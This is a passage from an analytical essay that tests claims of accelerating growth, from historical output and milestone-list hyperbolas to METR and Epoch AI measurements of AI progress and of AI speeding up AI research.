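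| Industry | Yes, growth doubled by about 1500 to 1540 | Yes, from about 1750 | Yes, between 1700 and 1820 | Not tested |

The industrial break is the only one that passes every test that can be applied to it. The case is strongest for output because Roodman found the break with a model that assumes continuous acceleration and has no break built in. His result shows that growth was faster than expected from the earlier trend, but it doesn't rule out an earlier trend. The figures for 1820 to 1913 fit both a hyperbola with an unusually strong nineteenth century and a single jump from slow to fast growth.

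The evidence for a break at the start of farming is weaker. Hanson's fit requires one, but it assumes that hunting populations grew steadily, and the regression evidence depends mainly on one data point. Regional surges are better evidence that something changed, although their dates vary by thousands of years and the cause may have been climate. No test here detects a break between then and 1500, but the figures are too uncertain to rule out a gradual rise in the growth rate during that time.

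## Lists of evolutionary and historical milestones

Records of human population and output can't show whether acceleration began before humans existed. To put early life, apes, cities and computers on a single curve, several writers have counted major events instead. The method has three steps:

1. List the most important events from the early universe, or from the origin of life, to the present.
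2. Divide 1 by the number of years from each event to the next. This gives a rate in events per year.
3. Fit a curve to the rates.

The proxy is therefore the frequency of milestones, many of which have little to do with intelligence, such as the formation of the Milky Way and the extinction of the dinosaurs.

### The lists and where they begin

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, merged 13 lists containing 302 dates. The lists include the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a museum timeline, a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer and one by Modis himself. He sorted the dates into intervals that get wider further back in time, choosing the widths so that each interval contained one cluster. This gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

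To measure complexity, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows. In the dates he published a year later, the gap is 2 billion years after the origin of life and 45 years after the milestone of about 1950 (the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA). The 1950 milestone must then have added 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life. That is hard to believe, and it follows entirely from the assumption of equal importance.

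Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* but left out the Big Bang, so his version starts with the Milky Way. Another of his charts shows 15 lists following much the same path. Thirteen of them are the lists that Modis merged, and a fourteenth is the merged list itself.

In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), the physicist Alexander Panov lists 19 "biospheric revolutions", starting with the origin of life and including the rise of oxygen, the first stone tools, farming and the information revolution of 1950. He admits that there is no exact method for choosing them. An earlier Russian version includes a twentieth, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

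More recently, Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, began with the domestication of fire.

| List | First event | Last event | Number of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 2002 | Big Bang | Internet, 1995 | 28 |
| Kurzweil, from Modis | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Internet, 1995 | 27 |
| Panov | Origin of life, 4 billion years ago | 1950 or 1991 | 19 or 20 |
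| Modis, 2025 | Domestication of fire | AI | 14 |

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, a researcher in Moscow, fitted the same kind of curve to Kurzweil's version of the Modis list and to Panov's. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reports singularity dates of 2029 and 2027. If y is the number of milestones per year and t is the year, the equations are

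Modis's list: y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003

Panov's list: y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01

Both powers are close to 1, so Korotayev rounds them to 1, which gives simple hyperbolas. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025), a reprint of the analysis, gives R² values of 0.9989 and 0.9991, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Korotayev points out that Kurzweil called this pattern exponential, although an exponential never reaches infinity. The best-fitting exponential has an R² of only 0.28 on the Modis list. Kurzweil also printed a diagram of a hyperbola a few pages after his milestone chart, apparently without noticing that the two curves had the same shape.

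Some of the confusion may come from the horizontal axis. Modis also fitted an exponential, but he plotted complexity against each milestone's number on the list instead of its date. In that fit, each gap between milestones is 47% as long as the one before, so the rate grows by a constant factor per milestone. Because the milestones get closer together, the same series is a hyperbola when plotted against the year, which is why Modis's "exponential" places infinitely many milestones before about 2026.

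Other researchers have fitted the same two lists and found different dates.

| List | Who fitted it | Singularity date | Each gap as a share of the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis (exponential version) | About 2026 | 47% |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 | 51% |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 | 49% |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 ± 15 | 37% |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 | 47% |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 | 39% |

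Bellina and colleagues quote Korotayev's equations as earlier results, then make their own fits. They anchor each curve to the last measured gap, so their dates depend heavily on a single interval. They also read Modis's dates as years before 2020, when he meant years before 2000. This puts the discovery of DNA's structure around 1970. Correcting the error would move their date for his list from 2058 to about 2038, and their forecasts of later milestones 20 years earlier.

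Neither Korotayev nor Modis expects the rate to go to infinity. Korotayev interprets the singularity date as a sign that acceleration must give way to a slowdown, and thinks the slowdown began some decades ago. Modis preferred an S-curve on which complexity grew fastest around 1990. It fitted his data better than the exponential did, but the two curves differ only over the last few milestones. He had just one date for each of those, so he had to assume the size of the errors.

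In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis compared the two forecasts with the following twenty years. He saw none of the milestones that the exponential had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. The S-curve had put the next milestone around 2033, but his 2025 paper already counts AI as one comparable to the internet. If that milestone dates from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came 27 years after the internet, while the previous gap was 45 years, so the pace would still have been rising by his own measure. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, nevertheless concludes that the rise may soon begin to slow.

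### Why the first event is the only start

Korotayev's equation for the Modis list implies a constant ratio between successive gaps. Let x be the number of years left until 2029.

1. The rate at any event is 2.054/x, so the gap to the next event is x/2.054, or about 49% of the time left.
2. At the next event, 51% of that time is left.
3. The next gap is again 49% of what is left, so it is 51% as long as the previous gap.

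An event 2,054 years before 2029 is therefore followed by gaps of 1,000, 513, 263 and 135 years. An event 2,054 million years before 2029 is followed by gaps of 1,000 million, 513 million, 263 million and 135 million years. (If the rate described a continuous flow of events, the ratio would be 61%, but Korotayev calculates it from the gap to the next event.)

No gap between milestones stands out from the others, so acceleration has no onset within the series. The only starting point is the first event, which the list's author chose. Extending the equation back one step from the origin of the Milky Way puts the previous milestone 19.5 billion years ago, before the universe existed.

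Panov also extended his series backwards. On his curve, the phase before the origin of life should have lasted 5 to 7 billion years, but the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, and the chemical evolution that led to life on Earth seems to have taken less than 200 million years. He suggested that the chemistry had developed on older planets and that life or its ingredients had then travelled through space, rather than concluding that the pattern began with life. He presents this as a hypothesis, but it assumes that the acceleration did not begin on Earth.

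Modis looked for separate bursts of acceleration by drawing seven small S-curves through his data. Their midpoints include the first stone tools about 4 million years ago, rock art 38,000 years ago, writing 6,000 years ago and the steam engine 225 years ago. Each burst could count as an onset, but he had too few milestones to fit the curves properly and drew them only as a visual guide.

### How the choice of events shapes the curve

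People remember recent events better and divide them more finely. One entry on the Modis list covers about 200 million years, combining the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of most major animal groups) with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, while the last 225 years have four entries. Panov's list treats the first 2.5 billion years of life as a single phase, but its last gap ends with the collapse of the Communist bloc. If that event doesn't belong on the same list as the origin of life, the rate calculated from the last gap is wrong.

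Sagan's list shows how much the choice of time scale affects the apparent pace of change. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, so each day in December represents about 41 million years. His list has 13 events between 570 million and 82 million years ago, mostly 40 million years apart, which shows no acceleration. Modis's merged list has only three milestones in that stretch. Modis reasonably suspected that Sagan had picked events to fill the days of the calendar, which would favour a steady pace. But Modis's own intervals get wider further back, so taking one milestone from each tends to produce gaps that shrink towards the present, which favours a hyperbola.

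The high R² values are weaker evidence of a regular pattern than they seem. The fits compare the logarithm of the rate with the logarithm of the time left, and both span about eight powers of ten, so large irregularities barely affect R². On Panov's list, R² is 0.9991 even though the gap between one event and the next ranges from 39% to 80% of the time left before 2027.

Even a random list would produce a high R². Suppose each gap between events takes up a random 20% to 80% of the time left. About 25 such gaps lead from 10 billion years ago to the middle of the twentieth century, and the expected R² is about 0.995. The real lists are somewhat more regular than this, but an R² close to 1 mostly reflects the selection of events at every scale from billions of years to decades.

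### A singularity that is always now

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that one of Kurzweil's milestone charts stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended the line to the present, it showed the singularity happening now. Kevin Kelly extended this objection in an essay on The Technium, arguing that Benjamin Franklin in 1800, or someone living when the first cities appeared, could have drawn the same chart and concluded that the singularity was happening in their own time.

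Kelly is right that a straight line on the chart always heads towards infinity at "now", because the horizontal axis measures time before the present on a logarithmic scale. But he argues from exponential growth, whereas a hyperbola reaches its singularity in a fixed year that an observer can estimate.

A rough test is to imagine observers at different times who knew Modis's milestones and Korotayev's constant of 2.054. The equation predicts that the time from the latest milestone to the singularity will be 1.054 times the gap between the last two milestones.

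| Latest milestone | Gap before it (years) | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy, about 440 BC | 2,470 | 2166 |
| Fall of Rome, rise of Islam, about 560 | 997 | 1611 |
| Renaissance, about 1460 | 901 | 2411 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 314 | 2106 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 125 | 2032 |
| Transistor and DNA, 1950 | 50 | 2003 |
| Internet, 1995 | 45 | 2042 |

Franklin would have predicted a singularity about three centuries away, so a fitted hyperbola does not always place the singularity near the forecaster's own time. But the estimates move by hundreds of years from one milestone to the next, and this test is generous because it uses a list made in hindsight. Franklin's own list would probably have included several events from his lifetime, which would have shortened the last gap and brought the predicted date closer.

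Korotayev describes a real example from 1909, when the American historian Henry Adams estimated singularity dates from human history. One version of his calculation gave 1921 and another gave 2025. Bellina and colleagues describe the same problem with population data. A forecast made in Charlemagne's time would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and one made in Napoleon's time only 30.

### How independent are the lists?

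Korotayev says he had serious doubts about milestone lists, including their choice of events and dates, but began to take them seriously when two lists gave nearly the same equation. Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, had compiled these lists without knowing about each other's work. Modis used only Western sources, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists, and they had no source in common. Panov's later English version shared one source with Modis's list, *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, so Korotayev analysed the Russian version. The origin of life is the only milestone to which both lists give essentially the same name and date.

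This is good evidence that neither man copied the other, but their lists could still share a bias. Both wanted to cover billions of years in 20 to 30 events, and both made their lists shortly after 2000. The singularity date has to fall soon after a list's last events, because the time left can't be much longer than the last gap, so it isn't surprising that both dates fall in the early twenty-first century.

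From the first gap to the last, each gap averages 47% of the length of the previous one on the Modis list and 37% on Panov's. Panov's gaps shrink faster mainly because he used fewer events to cover a similar range. Korotayev's equations make the lists look more alike than they are, partly because he rounds the exponent from 1.01 to 1, which raises the calculated rate 4 billion years ago by 25%.

The lack of shared milestones also weakens Korotayev's argument. If lists of different events produce the same curve, the curve may reflect how people make such lists more than the events themselves.

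Panov's list wasn't independent of earlier claims about acceleration either. For human history, he followed the divisions of two Russian scholars, Igor Diakonov and Sergei Kapitza. Diakonov had already argued that history was accelerating towards a singularity, and Kapitza had estimated that each period was 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the last. Panov says his own figure of 2.67 confirms their work, but some agreement was to be expected because he used their divisions.

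Modis tested his method on Richard Coren's list of 13 events. The S-curve's midpoint was about 1860 instead of 1990. Modis called the agreement exceptionally good for such a short list, but conceded that it must be partly luck. Other short lists generally agreed much less well.

### Why milestones and population are different hyperbolas

Korotayev thinks the match with von Foerster's population formula, which goes to infinity in 2026, strengthens his case. He argues that the two equations, which look the same, describe two aspects of one process. Bellina and colleagues reject this because the total population follows a hyperbola, but only the rate of milestones does. The total number of milestones grows much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1 divided by the time left.

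When the time left falls from 1,000 years to 10, a population growing hyperbolically becomes 100 times as large. Over the same period, Korotayev's equation for the Modis list gives only about seven more milestones, the same number as it gives for the period between 1 billion and 10 million years ago.

The population record can't confirm that milestones have been accelerating since the origin of life, because population and milestones are different quantities, even if their curves share a formula and nearly the same singularity date.

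## Measurements of AI progress and claims that acceleration has begun

A change of pace is much easier to date in AI progress than in milestone lists, which cover billions of years with a few dozen events. AI developers release several models a month, each with an exact date and a set of test scores, although this record covers only a few years. METR and Epoch AI have assembled most of the evidence, and both of their series rise faster from about 2024.

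### METR's time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and found that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, although growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

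Its later estimates are faster.

| Published | Tasks | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 to March 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | The same 170 | 2023 to November 2025 | 165 days |
| January 2026 | The same 170 | 2024 to November 2025 | 109 days |
| January 2026 | 228 | 2023 to November 2025 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | 228 | 2024 to November 2025 | 89 days |
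| November 2026 | New set with longer tasks | Public models up to late 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

On the original 170 tasks, the doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting date, so growth sped up even while the test stayed the same. The new tasks made the speed-up look larger. On the old set, the time horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, doubling every 159 days. On the new set, METR put the same two models at 3.6 and 214 minutes, a doubling every 109 days. Switching from the old tasks to the new ones at GPT-5 would add a sudden 55% gain that came entirely from the change of test.

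By 2026 too few tasks were hard enough to test the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a harder set, on which the best public models reached 27 hours for tasks with checkable answers. It reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, slightly longer than the 89 days that METR had reported in January. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the two figures give no reason to think that the growth rate kept rising during 2026. They suggest that the doubling time changed once, from about seven months to three or four.

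The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the same change as a rise from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to tenfold growth afterwards, and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That spending could grow quickly for a while because it started from a very low level, but not once it made up a large share of the total. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

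The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models covered most of the easier range in 2024, so steady improvement would have looked like a burst of growth that year. GPT-4 Turbo, released in April, had a time horizon of about 7 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, released in December, had one of 39 minutes.

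But the uneven scale can't explain the growth that followed, because all of it came after the easy stretch. On METR's 228 tasks, the time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which is one doubling every 113 days.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that affects all tasks equally cancels out when one model is compared with another. The analysis could not test for an error that grows with task length, which might arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. METR had measured human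 times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest.

### Epoch AI's break in 2024

Epoch AI got its date of April 2024 as follows:

1. It listed every model that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. There were 17.
2. It chose 5,000 possible dates for a bend. For each one, it fitted two straight lines that meet on that date.
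3. It kept the date that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

A two-line model always fits at least as well as a one-line model, so Epoch AI penalised the extra constants. The two-line model still scored better, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line model scored better in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the penalty. The 90% interval is March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the speed-up and 1.3 to 3.1 times for its size. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller speed-up, 40%, in October 2024.

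A two-line fit will also put a bend in a smooth curve. If the index had followed a parabola, steepening by the same amount every month, and the data were evenly spaced, the best-fitting bend would fall exactly halfway through whatever period the analyst chose. The halfway point of Epoch AI's data is December 2023, well inside its interval for the date of the bend. Epoch AI's first analysis compared two lines only with one line, so it could not rule out a smooth curve.

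In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including a parabola, an exponential and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. Three of the measures showed acceleration: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test didn't establish which shape is correct.

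Epoch AI found no acceleration in the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools. That may be because developers had not trained models for these conditions, or because only about a year of data came before the first reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically.

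The two separate lines may also explain why the first analysis put the bend in April 2024, although the first reasoning models did not come out until September. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other line and, if extended backwards, meets it in early February 2024. The first method required its two lines to meet, so it could represent a sudden jump in September only by starting the faster line months earlier. If the jump was real, September 2024 is a better date for the onset than April.

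The reasoning line is based on 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 and has stayed close to straight, with no clear upward bend. By mid-August 2026, no public model had beaten the last of them, Claude Fable 5, so the record was two points below the line.

### Hyperbolas and superexponential forecasts

Cam Pedersen went looking for a hyperbola in AI data in the half-joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, published in early 2026. Pedersen fitted

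y = k/(t* − t) + c

to five series, where t is time, t* is the singularity date, and k and c are constants. A hyperbola with a very distant t* is almost a straight line, so a fit to straight data keeps improving as t* moves further away. Pedersen therefore accepted a date only if the fit was best at some finite t* and got worse beyond it. Only one series passed, the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, and it gave a date in 2034. Test scores, tokens (pieces of text) per dollar, gaps between major releases and the share of code written by AI all fitted a line better. Pedersen concluded that human excitement was accelerating and the machines were not.

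Pedersen's analysis works better as a joke than as a test. The scores came from MMLU, which has a maximum score of 100%, so they had to level off. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The series for AI-written code had only two points. None of this is good evidence that AI ability grows linearly, but it shows how easily a fitted singularity date can come from the wrong quantity.

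Ege Erdil, who wrote the Metaculus essay on hyperbolic growth, used spending instead of test scores. He took B = 0.5 from Roodman's work on world output and looked for the constant r that sets the time scale. His rough figures were $100 billion a year invested in AI, and AI revenue that rose from $50 billion in 2021 to $60 billion in 2022. Measured as shares of world output, these are 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0006. The equation then gives

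0.0001 = r × 0.001^1.5, so r ≈ 3

The equivalent value for human history is about 0.05, so on this estimate AI improves about 60 times as fast. If AI could replace all human work and the whole world economy went into improving it, growth would become infinite in 1/(B × r) years, or about eight months. This result is only as reliable as B, which Erdil borrowed from economic history, and the spending figures, which a reader argued were far too high for the cost of training models. It also doesn't date the start of the acceleration, because the eight months begin whenever AI becomes able to replace people.

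Other forecasters assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If each takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first, and the curve is a hyperbola with B of about 0.15. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, it reaches infinity in three years. But after 14.4 months, when an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling has doubled four times, the hyperbola is only 1.8 times as high. METR (2026) says its choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so the data could fit both curves for more than a year.

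A superexponential fit can also suggest that growth has been speeding up all along when it changed only once. Garfinkel showed this for economic data, using an artificial population that jumped from no growth to steady growth. Adding up companies' revenue has a similar effect. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth rises towards tenfold a year, even if neither company speeds up.

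The best-known superexponential forecast is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in the forum discussion *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's time horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's curve put this horizon at four hours by the end of the year, almost ten times as long, and called this strong evidence against the curve. But 15 months later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that research at Anthropic was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both can be right, because the commenter was comparing time horizons with the scenario and Mowshowitz was comparing the speed of research.

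Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that none of these curves describes real work. He compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the time horizon extrapolated from METR's data was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. That gap isn't surprising, since METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR itself expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, the acceleration in METR's series applies mainly to self-contained tasks with clear instructions.

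### Takeoff by definition

The onset can also be defined as the point when AI crosses a threshold chosen in advance. In 2023, Davidson counted AI "takeoff" from the point at which AI could automate 20% of tasks. This usefully measures what AI can do in the economy, but AI could pass this or any other threshold without its progress accelerating. The date also depends on how finely the analyst divides work into tasks and how reliable AI must be before a task counts.

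Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that takeoff had started, but he set no threshold that others could use to check the date. By then, Epoch AI's index had been rising at its faster rate for about nine months, so progress had picked up. If takeoff means that AI is driving its own improvement, though, there was little evidence for it at the time.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold closer to that meaning in its safety policy, the point at which AI "dramatically" accelerates research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure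 above 2 plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

The difference that determined whether the onset had happened was thus far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading its later research that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been passed.

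### Does AI speed up AI research?

A feedback loop requires better AI to make AI research faster. Asking researchers is the easiest way to measure this and the least reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and found that it provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR work had shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

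Counting output avoids that problem, but an increase in code does not imply an equal increase in research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a machine writes it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

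In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all spent eight hours on the same task, making a training program run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is direct evidence that a better model made people faster at improving AI, which a feedback loop requires. But the study was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured result, and it doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI.

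The broadest study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

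Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

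This would be a second acceleration, because METR's baseline starts at about the time of Epoch AI's first break. Two increases in three years would be better evidence of a rising growth rate than one. But Epoch AI's line for public models showed no second break up to the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes the difference to unreleased models. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a second acceleration therefore depends largely on models that outsiders can't test.

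The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not responsible. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made progress about two thirds faster than it would otherwise have been. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

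These estimates separate the break of 2024 from the onset of the loop's large effect. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the break came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help, so the loop can't have caused it. New training methods are a better explanation, and Popst suspects that their effect will fade as they become expensive to scale up. If METR is right about Anthropic, the loop began to make a large difference only around 2026.

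Even then, AI had sped up only some of the work. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and that models scored the arguments worse than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

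If research needs this kind of judgement at every stage, faster coding will help less and less as judgement takes up a growing share of the time. If half of a project's time goes on judgement that AI can't speed up, even instant coding can only double the pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the following year, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the parts the company redacted.
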